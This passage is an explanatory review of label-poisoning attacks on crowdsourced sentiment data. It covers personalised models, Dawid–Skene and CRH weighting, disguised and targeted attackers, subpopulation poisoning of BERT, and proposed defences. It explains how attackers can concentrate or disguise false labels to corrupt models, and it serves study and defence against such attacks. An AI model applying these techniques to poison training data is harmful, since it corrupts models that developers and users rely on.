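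User-ID had a significant advantage on clean labels in experiment 1, but not here. The personalised models may have had less data about each annotator this time. The researchers split the texts into "past", "present" and two "future" parts to imitate a system in use. Their diagram suggests that the models' data about annotators in the test fold came mostly from the "past" part, which holds 15% of the texts, or about 65 annotations for the average person.

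HuBi-Medium declined the least, losing about 8.7 points of R² in total. It lost about 1.05 points for each additional 10% of attackers up to 30%, 2.4 points for the next 10%, and 3.12 points for the 10% after that. This table compares the cumulative loss with a squared curve scaled to reach the same total.

| Attacker share | HuBi-Medium's loss | Squared curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 1.1 | 0.3 |
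| 20% | About 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 30% | About 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 40% | About 5.6 | 5.5 |
| 50% | About 8.7 | 8.7 |

From 30% upwards the match is very close, as expected if a fixed fraction of the attack carried over to genuine annotators. In the earlier illustration, a text-only model would lose about 16 points when *q* is 50% on half of the texts. Compared with that rough estimate, HuBi-Medium avoided a little under half of the damage.

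The scales of the charts suggest that R² fell well below zero for the negative group but stayed above zero for the positive and ambiguous groups. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the damage is greatest for the negative group.

### Why a small attack seemed to help the baseline

With 10% attackers, the baseline's score for the neutral group rose sharply, and with 20% it fell again. Ferdinan and Kocoń attribute this to the flip rule, under which attackers always set "neutral" to 0. Most genuine annotators had also given keyword texts a 0 for this group, so a few tampered labels agreed with the honest majority. At 20%, the tampered labels started to outweigh honest labels of 1.

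Agreement with the majority isn't enough by itself to improve R², because a model that already predicts the right average would get worse. The attack helps only if the model was overestimating how neutral these texts were. Suppose 30% of genuine annotators would call a comment neutral but the baseline predicts 0.40. Attackers who supply a fraction *q* of the labels shrink the prediction to (1 − *q*) × 0.40:

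| *q* | Prediction | Squared distance from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.0036 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.0004 |
| 30% | 0.28 | 0.0004 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.0100 |

In this example the improvement continues past 20%, but the measured score had already dropped by then. A smaller initial error would make the improvement end sooner but would also shrink it. The flip rule probably explains why the attack did no harm at first. The sharp rise and fall may be due in large part to which eight people happened to be the attackers.

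No model predicted the neutral group well. The chart for this group only goes up to an R² of 0.04, so all three models did little better than always predicting the average. The positive group showed a similar effect that lasted longer, and the baseline's score started to fall only when attackers exceeded 20%. Together, these two groups raised the baseline's average score at attacker shares of 10% and 20%.

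### Why User-ID lost its advantage at 50%

User-ID's result at 50% is surprising, because attackers who always tamper should be the easiest to separate. Their identity and the presence of a keyword completely determine the label, so the model must have failed to make full use of the data.

Ferdinan and Kocoń attribute the failure to the small number of annotators per text. They argue that when few people label the same comment, User-ID learns to rely much more on the text than on the identity token. A large number of malicious labels then changes how the model represents the text, which affects the predictions for everyone. They suggest that more annotators per text would force the model to use the identity token, since the text alone cannot explain why people labelled it differently. GoEmotions has at most five annotators per text, so they left testing this idea for another dataset.

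Three passes over the training data may also have been too few for the model to learn what the identity tokens mean. These tokens are new and start without any meaning, while the rest of DistilBERT has already learned from large amounts of text. Neither explanation has direct support, because the researchers did not vary the number of annotators per text or the length of training.

User-ID coped well in experiment 1 when half of the crowd attacked, but no more than about a quarter of the labels on any kind of text had been tampered with. When half of the crowd attacked in experiment 2, half of the labels on keyword texts had been tampered with. This higher concentration of tampered labels is only one possible reason for the different outcomes, because the experiments also differed in how the researchers split the data and summarised the runs.

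HuBi-Medium stayed ahead at 50%, and Ferdinan and Kocoń give two reasons. Training can optimise its separate annotator vectors more precisely than single tokens, and its word biases keep malicious labels from changing the text representation too much. The first reason is plausible, but the word biases could help or hurt, because they absorb part of the attack and also apply it to every annotator. Testing a version of HuBi-Medium without them would have helped to settle this, but the researchers did not include one.

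### What the experiments support

The paper's abstract states that the personalised model "outperforms the baseline consistently at any malicious annotation level". This is true of User-ID in experiment 1 but not in experiment 2, where the baseline had the higher average at 10% and 20%, and User-ID had no significant advantage at 50%. The introduction also claims that the personalised models' advantage increases as the group of attackers grows, but User-ID's advantage did not increase between 40% and 50%.

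The paper's conclusion is more careful but easy to misread. It states that the attack's effects become significant when attackers exceed 30% of annotators. The significance tests compared different models at the same attacker share, not each model with its own score on clean labels. So 30% is roughly the share at which the researchers could tell the models apart. It isn't a safe level of attack, since HuBi-Medium had already lost about 3 points by then.

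Damage and the gap between models can change independently. If an attack lowers both models' scores by 5 points, the gap stays the same. If one model is better at predicting honest disagreement, there is a gap even without an attack. Developers need to know the damage to decide whether to worry about attackers, and the gap to choose between architectures.

The evidence also covers only one dataset, one flip rule and one small language model. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) suggests that the choice of language model could matter a great deal. It tested reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score a chatbot's answers. These models had no information about who had labelled what. The researchers randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a growing share of the training pairs. The average difference between the two answers' scores halved when about 16% of pairs were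 swapped for a model based on DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one based on Gemma, with 2 billion. Random swaps are less harmful than a keyword attack, but the twofold difference between these two models suggests that DistilBERT's numbers may not apply to larger ones.

Ferdinan and Kocoń acknowledge that personalised models need testing on other tasks and against more sophisticated attacks. One obvious attack would be to spread the false labels over many accounts. A personalised model learns an attacker's habits from the labels under one identity, so it would have little to learn from if the attacker changed accounts after every few comments. Ferdinan and Kocoń followed their 2023 paper with a 2024 journal article on the subject, *Fortifying NLP Models against Poisoning Attacks*.

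### A filter for people who never labelled anything

Most people who use a sentiment classifier or a hate-speech filter have never labelled anything for it, so the developer of a personalised model must decide whose predictions to show them.

Averaging the predictions for all known annotators would undo the protection. In the example with ten annotators, a perfect personalised model predicts 1 for the three attackers and 0 for the other seven. The average is 0.3, the same as the baseline's prediction, because averaging accurate predictions of everyone's labels gives the average label, including the attackers' contribution. Taking the majority of the predicted labels, as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues do, would give the right answer here but fail once attackers outnumbered genuine annotators.

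The developer could instead average only over people they trust, though if they know whom to trust, they could also have removed everyone else's labels before training. The personalised model still has some advantage, because it can learn general features of language from the labels of people whose honesty is uncertain.

For this reason, Ferdinan and Kocoń's results apply most directly to services that already know their users, such as a social network that hides posts based on what each person has reported. They are less relevant to general-purpose filters for hate speech, which the paper's introduction describes as the bigger challenge.

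New users could supply a few labels first. Kocoń and colleagues trained personalised models on comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, using only annotators with at least 20 labels. The models had about 13 training comments per person. One of these models, HuBi-Medium, raised the F1 score for hate speech from 52.9 to 59.9 and for sentiment from 58.1 to 61.3, but its accuracy on sentiment was 48.3%, against 48.4% for the baseline. As far as the researchers knew, all of these labels were honest, so the results show that a short labelling history can help, but not that it protects against attackers.

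### Personalised models since 2023

Researchers have since built larger and more flexible personalised models, though mostly to capture honest disagreement. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, some recent models generate a small set of adjustable weights for each annotator, which scales better than storing a vector for each one.

Large language models can gain much more from knowing the annotator than DistilBERT did. In *Personalized Large Language Models* (2024), Woźniak, Koptyra and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters on GoEmotions. They added a line with the annotator's ID to each prompt and used all 28 emotion categories. When the models had a classification layer, the ID raised their F1 scores by 13 to 17 points, with Mistral 7B improving from 26.8 to 43.9. A model that depends this strongly on identity might separate attackers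 better than User-ID did, but Woźniak and colleagues did not add any malicious labels.

They also tried to personalise models without further training, by including one or two of a person's earlier labels in the prompt. On GoEmotions, GPT-4's F1 score stayed at about 27. On a dataset of unhealthy online conversations, two examples raised it from 24.9 to 30.6. Adding one or two examples is therefore not a reliable way to personalise a model for new users.

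Two studies from late 2026 give reasons to expect less from personalisation. One, *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets, leaving out GoEmotions because its labels are not ratings on a scale. The algorithms made larger errors for annotators who often disagreed with others. They did not predict a person's labels significantly better when that person had labelled more texts.

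This may be because the algorithms pull unusual annotators towards the consensus. If so, they do not treat each annotator fully separately, and attackers' labels could affect the predictions for genuine annotators in the same way. The finding also means that personalised models may be least helpful to the sincere dissenters they are supposed to serve.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, built a reward model that splits each person's preferences into two parts:

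wᵤ = w̄ + δᵤ

where w̄ is shared by everyone and δᵤ belongs to person *u*. They could then set every δᵤ to zero and see what the personal part had contributed. On Community Alignment, a large collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, accuracy changed by only 0.07 percentage points, well within the margin of error. On a second collection, PRISM, a direction fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a direction fitted to somebody else.

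The method did work when personal differences were strong. In artificial data where people often had opposite preferences, a person's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another person's. Attackers who follow a fixed rule might stand out in the same way, even where honest people are hard to tell apart. Attackers who tamper only occasionally might not, and their false labels would then mostly affect the shared part.

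A new user would get that shared part. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted a personal part for each new user from five of that user's choices, accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower than with the shared part alone, and more data only closed the gap. But the model learns the shared part from everyone's choices, so any attackers in the crowd would have some influence on it.

The closest comparison with deliberate attacks comes from recommendation systems, where fake accounts are a familiar problem and from which HuBi-Medium borrows its design. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) includes tests of an existing attack on a standard set of film ratings. In one system, the attack raised the rate at which a popular target film appeared among the top 20 recommendations from 8.7% to 11.1%. In another, it raised the rate for an unpopular film from 0.46% to 0.78%. The attack changed the recommendations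 even though these systems represent each user separately.

*NUTMEG* addresses both honest disagreement and bad labels before training. It uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic differences between groups. In tests on artificial data, it recovered the correct labels better than traditional aggregation when groups systematically disagreed. The tests varied the rate of spam, which is easier to recognise than attackers who consistently agree with each other.

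## What happens when labels are combined before training

Ferdinan and Kocoń gave their models every label separately. Many developers instead combine the labels for each text and train on the result. Weighting annotators by their estimated reliability may not stop attackers, because weighting methods usually infer reliability from agreement alone. They therefore give more weight to whichever side initially appears to be right, even if that side is the attackers.

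### Dawid–Skene: a table of error rates for each annotator

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known weighting method in 1979. It gives every annotator a table of error rates, like the transition tables described earlier, with the unknown true label in the rows. With two labels, each table needs only two numbers. One is α, the chance that the annotator marks a truly negative text as negative. The other is β, the chance that they mark any other text as not negative. The method estimates the tables and the true labels together:

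1. Guess each text's label, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each annotator agrees with them, which gives everyone's α and β.
3. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each text is negative, given who chose which label and how reliable they are.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using these probabilities in place of the guesses, until they stop changing.

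In the next example, A and B are honest and make one mistake each. C is an attacker who reverses every label.

| Texts | Truth | A | B | C | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Negative | Negative | Negative | Not | Negative | Negative |
| 5 | Negative | Not | Negative | Not | Not | Negative (80% sure) |
| 6–9 | Not | Not | Not | Negative | Not | Not |
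| 10 | Not | Not | Negative | Negative | Negative | Not (80% sure) |

The majority vote gets texts 5 and 10 wrong. When the method compares the annotators with these imperfect guesses, A gets α = 0.8 and β = 1, B gets α = 1 and β = 0.8, and C gets 0.2 for both. It then calculates how likely the three labels on text 5 would be under each possible truth:

- If the text is negative: 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.16
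- If it is not: 1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

Half of the guesses were "negative", so the two labels start out equally likely, and the probability that text 5 is negative is 0.16 ÷ 0.20, or 80%. The same calculation corrects text 10. In the next round, C's α and β fall to 0.04, and the probability that text 5 is negative rises to 96%.

A and B disagree about text 5, and C's label settles the matter because the method reads it backwards. With two labels, someone who is always wrong is as informative as someone who is always right. If an annotator has the same accuracy *a* on both kinds of text, each of their labels has a weight of

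ln(a ÷ (1 − a))

With two sentiment classes, each annotator's vote can be weighted by the log-odds of their accuracy, ln(p/(1 − p)). This weight is 1.39 for an accuracy of 80%, zero for 50%, and −1.39 for 20%, and a negative weight reverses the vote. Reversal is less useful with four classes, because a label from someone who always lies rules out only one class, unless their lies follow a pattern.

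### How weighting can turn against honest annotators

If B also reversed every label, the majority vote would be wrong on all ten texts. Starting from that vote, the method would reach the wrong solution, rating B and C as perfect and treating A's labels as reversed. This is the label-flip symmetry that Wullschleger and colleagues describe.

In a larger crowd, the change can be sudden. Suppose 20 honest annotators, each right 80% of the time, label every text. Attackers who know the right answer also label every text and always give the wrong one. The table assumes many texts and a method that estimates one accuracy per person.

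| | 9 attackers (31%) | 13 attackers (39%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote correct | 80% of texts | 41% of texts |
| Honest annotators' agreement with the vote | 73% | 52% |
| Attackers' agreement with the vote | 20% | 59% |
| Correct after one round of weighting | Nearly 100% | 0% |

With nine attackers, the vote is right often enough to identify them, and weighting annotators by their agreement with it corrects nearly all the remaining errors. With 13, the attackers agree with the vote more often than the honest annotators do, so they receive higher weights and determine the label of every text, including those the unweighted vote got right.

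*Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in real labels. Its PosSent dataset has 1,000 tweets about companies, which 85 annotators labelled as positive or negative. Each tweet had 20 labels, and the annotators were right about 80% of the time on average. The researchers added enough attackers to make up between 10% and 60% of the crowd. At 60%, the crowd had about 127 attackers and the 85 original annotators.

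When the attackers always gave the wrong answer, accuracy under majority voting at first fell almost linearly as their share grew. Dawid–Skene and two other probabilistic methods, BCC and KOS, resisted small attacks better, but their accuracy dropped to zero once the attacker share passed 40% to 50%. This threshold is slightly higher than in the illustration, perhaps because real annotators differ in skill and the methods can rely on the best of them.

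Across all attacker shares up to 50%, the choice of method made little difference on PosSent. Tahmasebian and colleagues summarise each method by the area under its accuracy curve, which ranged from 32.9 for majority voting to 35.0 for the best method. The difference was larger on a second dataset, in which annotators judged whether two product descriptions matched. Dawid–Skene scored 42.9 there and majority voting 34.8. Each pair of descriptions had only three labels, and an annotator's performance on other items is more useful when each item has so few. Most GoEmotions comments have three to five annotators, which is closer to the product data than to PosSent.

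### Why less tampering can do more harm

Attackers who always lie are easy to recognise, so Tahmasebian and colleagues also tested attackers who sometimes answer honestly. They call the chance of an honest answer "disguise", which is 1 minus the tampering probability *p*. At a disguise of 0.2, attackers tamper with 80% of their labels. If they are 30% of the crowd and each label as many items as other annotators do, they tamper with 24% of all labels, compared with 30% if they always lied.

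Under majority voting, attackers who disguised themselves by answering honestly some of the time only weakened their attack. With the methods that resist attackers best, a little disguise lowered accuracy because the attackers were no longer detected, but more disguise raised it again as their honest answers began to help. The most harmful level of disguise varied by method, but once disguise reached 0.7, more honest answers improved accuracy under every method.

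The weights explain why. The simulated attackers are always right when they answer honestly, so their accuracy equals the disguise:

| Disguise | Tampering probability | Weight of the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | The method reverses it completely |
| 0.2 | 80% | −1.39 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 20% | +1.39 |

An attacker who flips every label gives the developer useful information, because the developer can reverse them. The labels become less informative as the share flipped falls towards 50%, where they are worthless. Below 50%, they are right more often than wrong, so they help again. For a majority vote or a text-only model, by contrast, the damage generally rises with the share of labels flipped.

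This also limits the damage random lying can do. If a method has estimated everyone's error rates correctly, independent, random tampering can at worst make the attackers' labels useless. In practice, methods have to estimate those rates from the same poisoned data. KOS, which keeps one reliability score per person, was less accurate at assessing disguised attackers than Dawid–Skene and BCC, which keep a full table of error rates for each person.

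### Saving the lies for chosen texts

Attackers can do better by choosing which texts to mislabel. Suppose they falsify their labels on a tenth of the texts and answer correctly on the rest. Their accuracy is then 90%, which gives each of their labels a weight of 2.20, while an honest annotator with 80% accuracy gets 1.39. On a targeted text with 20 honest labels, about 16 will be right and 4 wrong, so the correct label leads by 12. Attackers need 13 labels to overturn a majority vote but only 8 to overturn the weighted one. Once they win on the targeted texts, the method counts their false labels as correct, which raises the attackers' weight further.

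Tahmasebian and colleagues let attackers target a tenth of the PosSent tweets. As the attacker share grew, overall accuracy rose because of the attackers' honest labels on the other tweets, while accuracy on the targeted tweets fell. Dawid–Skene and BCC lost the most accuracy on the targeted tweets, although both had resisted the untargeted attack well. Both methods recovered when the attackers mislabelled a large enough share of the tweets to become noticeable.

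Two other methods resisted the targeted attack best. One, LAA-S, is a neural network that compresses all the votes on a text into one label and then tries to reconstruct the votes from it. It keeps no explicit reliability score for attackers to build up. The other, MV-Soft, uses Jagabathula and colleagues' penalty for disagreement. It is unclear why MV-Soft succeeds. Tahmasebian and colleagues suggest that it penalises attackers who form the majority on a text, but the penalty is smaller for larger groups.

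Keyword attackers also deliberately mislabel only texts containing certain keywords, which receive about 9% of all annotations in GoEmotions. Suppose an attacker marks all of these texts as negative when none of them is, and matches the consensus on 80% of other texts, as honest annotators do. The attacker still matches the consensus on about 73% of all texts. A method that weights each person by a single accuracy figure therefore gives the attacker's labels about 71% of the weight of an honest annotator's, even on the keyword texts, where the attacker's labels are always false.

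### Attackers who know the other labels

*Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied attackers who can see every honest label and know that the developer uses Dawid–Skene. The attackers choose labels to change as many results as possible while keeping their estimated reliability high. In general, they agree with the honest annotators where the outcome is settled and lie where it is close.

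The effect of planned attacks depended heavily on the dataset. On 2,134 photographs of smiles, which annotators had judged genuine or not, an attacker share of 27% changed nearly half of the results. Attackers who contradicted everyone had little effect at the same share. Two planned attackers with 250 labels each changed more than 10% of the results. On the 1,000 tweets that Tahmasebian and colleagues used, planned attacks changed at most about 2% of the results.

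This may be partly because each tweet had 20 labels and each photograph only about eight. But the product pairs had only three each, and the attack changed fewer of the pairs than of the photographs. Smiles may also be harder to judge, which would leave more close votes to overturn. These results also count any labels that the attackers accidentally corrected.

In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) let attackers choose which texts to label, as some platforms do, but did not tell them how the developer would combine the labels. The attackers planned their attack using a stand-in method. Such an attack can work on other methods because many have the same basic form. Chen and colleagues prove that majority voting, weighted voting and Dawid–Skene all add up weights for each possible label and differ only in how they set those weights.

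On the tweets, they added five attackers to the 85 annotators and measured how many correct results became wrong. Each attacker first labelled between 10% and 40% of the tweets, so attackers supplied about 2% to 9% of all labels. Under Dawid–Skene, the damage grew with the number of labels but reached only about 4%. In another test, each attacker labelled half of the tweets, or 11% of all labels together:

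| Method the attackers planned against | Majority vote | Weighted majority | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 11.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Weighted majority | 15.5% | 23.4% | 0.1% |
| Dawid–Skene | 8.6% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The columns show the share of correct results that each method lost. Dawid–Skene lost almost none to attacks planned against the simpler methods. An attack planned against Dawid–Skene harmed all three methods, and Dawid–Skene the most. Keeping the developer's method secret from attackers therefore gives only limited protection. The paper does not explain the steep rise from about 4% to 14% between 40% and 50% of the tweets, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

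These attackers could still see the honest labels. In a further test, they could see the honest labels for only 30% of the tweets, and the developer combined labels by weighted majority. Five attackers then overturned 0.16% of the correct results, or one or two tweets. Annotators who work alone and never see anyone else's labels know even less, although they may be able to guess which texts people will disagree about.

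Chen and colleagues also gave two attackers and the honest annotators ten check questions with known answers. On the tweets, the attackers averaged 86.9% and the honest annotators 79.5%. The researchers write that attackers generally appear more able than honest annotators, but this was true in only two of their four datasets. In the other two, the attackers scored about 75% and the honest annotators about 84%.

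### CRH: weighting scores by distance

Some projects ask for a score instead of a category, such as −100 for very negative and 100 for very positive. CRH, short for "conflict resolution on heterogeneous data", combines scores in two alternating steps. It calculates a weighted average for each text, beginning with equal weights:

x = Σ wᵤxᵤ ÷ Σ wᵤ

Then it updates each annotator's weight from the squared distances between their scores and those averages:

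wᵤ = ln(everyone's total squared distance ÷ annotator u's squared distance)

In this example, A and B are honest and C gives scores with the opposite sign.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Squared distance from the first averages | Weight after round 1 | Weight after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | −20 | 850 | 1.97 | 4.48 |
| B | 50 | −10 | 1,250 | 1.59 | 3.47 |
| C | −45 | 15 | 4,000 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

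The plain averages are 15 and −5. They become 35 and −12 after one round of weighting, and 44 and −15 after two, close to the honest averages of 45 and −15. By then C has almost no influence. CRH can ignore a flipper's scores but cannot make use of them by reversing them, because no annotator's distance can exceed the total and so weights never fall below zero.

Fang and colleagues attacked CRH on a dataset of 700 short texts. Thirty-eight annotators had scored the texts for emotion from −100 to 100, with ten scores per text. The attackers targeted 60 of the texts. They knew the method and the honest scores, and had to keep their own scores within the range honest annotators had given each text.

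With 10% attackers, the average squared error reached 93.69. Its square root, about 9.7 points, is the typical shift in a text's combined score. That is roughly a twentieth of the scale, enough to turn a mildly positive score negative but not a strongly positive one.

Even this 9.7-point shift is large for the number of attackers involved. Under the study's rule, each targeted text has one attacker and ten honest annotators when the attackers' share is 10%. If all 11 had equal weight, an attacker 60 points from the honest average would move the result by only 5.5 points. To move it by 9.7 points, that attacker would need about 1.9 times an honest annotator's weight.

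The attackers scored texts like the honest annotators did when they had little chance of changing the result. This raised their weights, so their scores counted for more on the other texts. When attackers were 20% of the crowd, they had higher weights than the honest annotators. They did less damage when they saw fewer of the honest scores.

### Two defences and what they assume

Fang and colleagues propose two changes to CRH. The first, **median of weighted averages**, sorts the scores for a text, divides them into groups, calculates a weighted average within each group, and takes the median of the group averages. For example, eight annotators with equal weights might give these scores, in four groups of two:

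| Group | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −80, −75 | −77.5 |
| 2 | 20, 30 | 25 |
| 3 | 35, 40 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 45, 50 | 47.5 |

If the two lowest scores come from attackers, the honest average is about 37. A plain average of all eight scores is 8, while the median of the group averages is about 31. The developer can use this median without knowing whether anyone is attacking. But the defence weakens if there are enough attackers to affect the middle groups. On a dataset of temperature forecasts with 30% attackers, the squared error was still 14.57, which corresponds to an error of about 3.8 degrees.

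The second defence, **maximise influence of estimation**, calculates how much the results would change without each annotator, removes those with the most influence, and runs CRH on the rest. It reduced the error more than the first defence. However, it assumes that the developer knows there is an attack, what the attackers want and how many of them there are, though not which texts they have targeted. A developer would rarely know all this, and one who overestimated the number of attackers would also remove honest annotators.

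Both defences treat distance or influence as a sign of dishonesty. If two readers sincerely found the text in the example deeply insulting, the median would reduce their effect in the same way.

### Results since 2025

In a recent comparison, Dawid–Skene still performed best against simple attackers. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* simulated twelve annotators, two of them adversaries, with five votes per item. Dawid–Skene recovered 94.4% of the labels, compared with 88.1% for a simpler weighted vote and 87.3% for majority voting. It kept a lead of at least three percentage points when mediocre annotators replaced the adversaries, so only part of its advantage came from handling attackers. The simpler weighted vote lost its small advantage over majority voting.

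*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of ranking AI systems from human ratings. Errors from majority voting grew when annotators were adversarial or differed widely. The paper's own method, which, like Dawid–Skene, estimates a table of error rates for each annotator, gave more stable rankings.

Wullschleger and colleagues tested item response models, which come from the theory of exams. In the simplest of these, the chance of a correct label depends on the annotator's ability θ minus the text's difficulty β:

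P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

On six crowd-labelled datasets with known answers, these models recovered the right labels more consistently than most competing methods, but were not the best on every dataset. Allowing for how hard each comment is to label makes sense for sentiment, because an annotator should lose less credit for disagreeing about a sarcastic comment than about an obvious insult.

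Wullschleger and colleagues also studied classifiers trained on crowd labels. Some methods that train directly on these labels and model each annotator's errors achieved higher F1 scores than training on majority votes. But no method significantly improved both F1 and calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. A sentiment model that reports how likely a reader is to take offence needs good calibration as well as accurate labels.

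### Does a single true label suit sentiment?

Tahmasebian and colleagues distinguish tasks with a universal right answer from recommendation systems, where ratings are personal opinions. They place sentiment labelling in the first group. This classification is reasonable for a tweet such as "The recent products of Apple is amazing", but less so for a joke that some readers enjoy and others find cruel.

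Suppose 20 annotators, each with an estimated accuracy of 80%, judge such a joke, and 12 find it negative while 8 do not. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, Dawid–Skene gives a 99.6% probability that the joke is negative. The method assumes that there is one correct answer and that eight people made independent mistakes. A model trained on its output would learn that the joke is almost certainly negative, but not that two fifths of the annotators disagreed.

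Bonagiri and colleagues argue that disagreement is information worth keeping, and their method keeps the probabilities instead of choosing the most likely label. This is better than discarding all uncertainty, but it does not solve the problem here, because their model still assumes that each item has one true level of quality. A probability of 60% therefore measures the method's uncertainty about the answer, not the share of people who hold one view. They also prove that their rankings become stable as the number of items grows, but only if the model's assumptions are correct.

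Weighting can also reduce a sincere minority's influence far below its share of the crowd. Suppose 70% of annotators match the consensus on 90% of texts, while the other 30%, who share a different sense of humour, match it on 60%. Each member of the larger group gets a weight of 2.20 and each member of the smaller group gets 0.41, so the smaller group has only 7% of the total weight.

Of the four annotators who labelled texts about the government, Dawid–Skene would handle the half-time saboteur well. It would treat his "not negative" labels as always right and his "negative" labels as only weak evidence. The sincere critic, who finds every text negative, would have no influence because her label is the same whatever the consensus is. The random clicker would have no influence either. The method measures only how well a label predicts the consensus, so it can use an attacker's labels and ignore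 those of an honest person with unusual opinions.

Dawid–Skene is a sensible choice for predicting how most people would read a text, provided that most annotators are honest and the attackers don't concentrate on a few texts. The plain average is better for predicting what share of readers would find a text negative, but it gives each false label the same weight as an honest one.

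## When a small group of attackers is enough

On GoEmotions, clear differences between the models appeared only when attackers made up 30% to 40% of the annotators. A crowd with 2% attackers may still be unsafe, because a model learns how to label a kind of text mainly from the labels on texts of that kind. Attackers who target one subject only need to outweigh the honest labels on that subject, so their share of the whole crowd can be the wrong quantity to measure.

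### A name that appears in 20 texts

Suppose 500 annotators label 10,000 texts. Each annotator labels 100 texts and each text gets five labels, for a total of 50,000. Ten annotators, or 2%, are attackers who want the model to treat a politician's name as negative. The name appears in 20 texts, and no genuine annotator finds any of them negative.

If the platform assigns texts at random, the attackers supply about 2 of the 100 labels on these texts. If annotators can choose their texts, the attackers can supply three of the five labels on each one. Each attacker needs only six labels for this and can label their other 94 texts honestly.

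| | Attackers spread evenly | Attackers seek out the name |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' share of the crowd | 2% | 2% |
| False labels on the 20 texts | About 2 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| False labels as a share of all labels | 0.004% | 0.12% |
| Average label (1 = negative) | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Texts with a wrong majority label | Almost certainly none | All 20 |

Three attackers could do the same by each labelling all 20 texts. They would be 0.6% of this crowd, or 0.006% of a crowd of 50,000. Under majority voting, the number of attackers needed depends on the number of votes per text, however large the crowd is.

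Random assignment blocks this attack because the attackers' expected share is then 2% on both rare and common subjects. On average, they would form a majority by chance on fewer than one of the 10,000 texts, and they couldn't choose which. Social networks that learn from users' reports lack this protection because attackers can choose which posts to report. Genuine users also rarely tell a platform that a post is harmless.

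The example also assumes that the model handles texts containing the name separately from other texts. Real texts contain other words that also appear in honestly labelled texts, so winning the vote on 20 texts may not change the model's predictions.

### Attacking one group of film reviews

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested this kind of attack on sentiment. They sorted film reviews into 100 clusters using a model's internal representation of the reviews. They then chose a cluster, added similar reviews with false labels to the 12,500 training reviews, and fine-tuned the language model BERT. The table shows how much the error rate rose on new reviews from the attacked cluster.

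| False reviews added per genuine review in the cluster | False share of the cluster | Worst-hit cluster | Average of the five worst-hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 5.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 1 | 50% | 20.4 points | 12.9 points |
| 2 | 67% | 50.6 points | 30.3 points |

The worst-hit cluster had about 130 reviews, so the largest attack on it added about 260, or 2% of the enlarged training set. Errors on reviews outside the attacked clusters rose by less than one percentage point. The damage was small until the false labels matched or outnumbered the honest ones in the cluster, which supports the argument about local share. But these are the clusters where the attacks did the most damage, so a typical cluster would be harder to attack. The attackers also added whole reviews, whereas annotators can only label the texts they receive.

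A subject that people can name may be harder to attack than a cluster of records the model already treats as similar. Jagielski and colleagues compared the two on census data, using education, race and gender to define the named groups. With two false records per genuine one, error rose by an average of 36.7 points in the five worst-hit clusters and 19.5 points in the five worst-hit named groups. Texts that contain "government" are a named group and may have little else in common.

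The researchers also prove a limit on defences against such attacks. Suppose a learner decides each group's label only from examples in that group, and the *n* training examples fall into *k* groups. The smallest group has at most *n*/*k* examples, so an attacker can match it with that many false ones. An attack of this size can change the learner's result more than half the time. With 12,500 examples and 100 groups, that is 125 false examples, or 1% of the original data. Real neural networks only partly fit this description, and even the largest attacks never reduced a group's accuracy to zero. The result also doesn't cover defences in which people check the data.

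### Why overall accuracy can hide the damage

The same problem appeared in Dahme's experiment with vehicle sounds, where falsely relabelling 48 truck sounds, 0.5% of the dataset, made the model misclassify 95.7% of trucks without lowering its overall accuracy. Flipping more labels did not raise the attack's success rate. Adding a visible patch to the sound images of the relabelled trucks also made no difference, so the attack needed only the false labels.

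Dahme gives a simple bound on how much accuracy such an attack can cost:

loss of accuracy ≤ β

where β is the attacked class's share of the data. If trucks are 3% of the test recordings and the model goes from classifying all of them correctly to none, it loses 3 points. The bound holds only if the attack leaves the other classes alone, and β should be the share in the test data. For the politician's name, which appears in 0.2% of texts, the largest possible loss is 0.2 points. For all 15 GoEmotions keywords together, which account for about 9% of annotations, it is about 9 points, so a developer would be much more likely to notice.

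The 48 flipped labels affected only about 26% of the training trucks, well short of a local majority. The attack probably succeeded because cars made up 84% of the dataset. When a truck sounds somewhat like a car, thousands of honest car labels push the model towards "car", as do the false ones. In sentiment data, rare emotions could be vulnerable for the same reason. Only 39 GoEmotions training comments have grief as their single label, so ten flips would affect 26% of them.

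The acoustic result has weaknesses. The success rates suggest a test set of only about 39 trucks, and the study used one small network with three random starting points. Accuracy also did not fall at all, which is odd. If the clean model had recognised every truck, misclassifying 95.7% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. Perhaps the clean model already misclassified many trucks as other vehicles, such as buses, and the attack mostly replaced one mistake with another.

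### How a rare signal lowers the share a group needs

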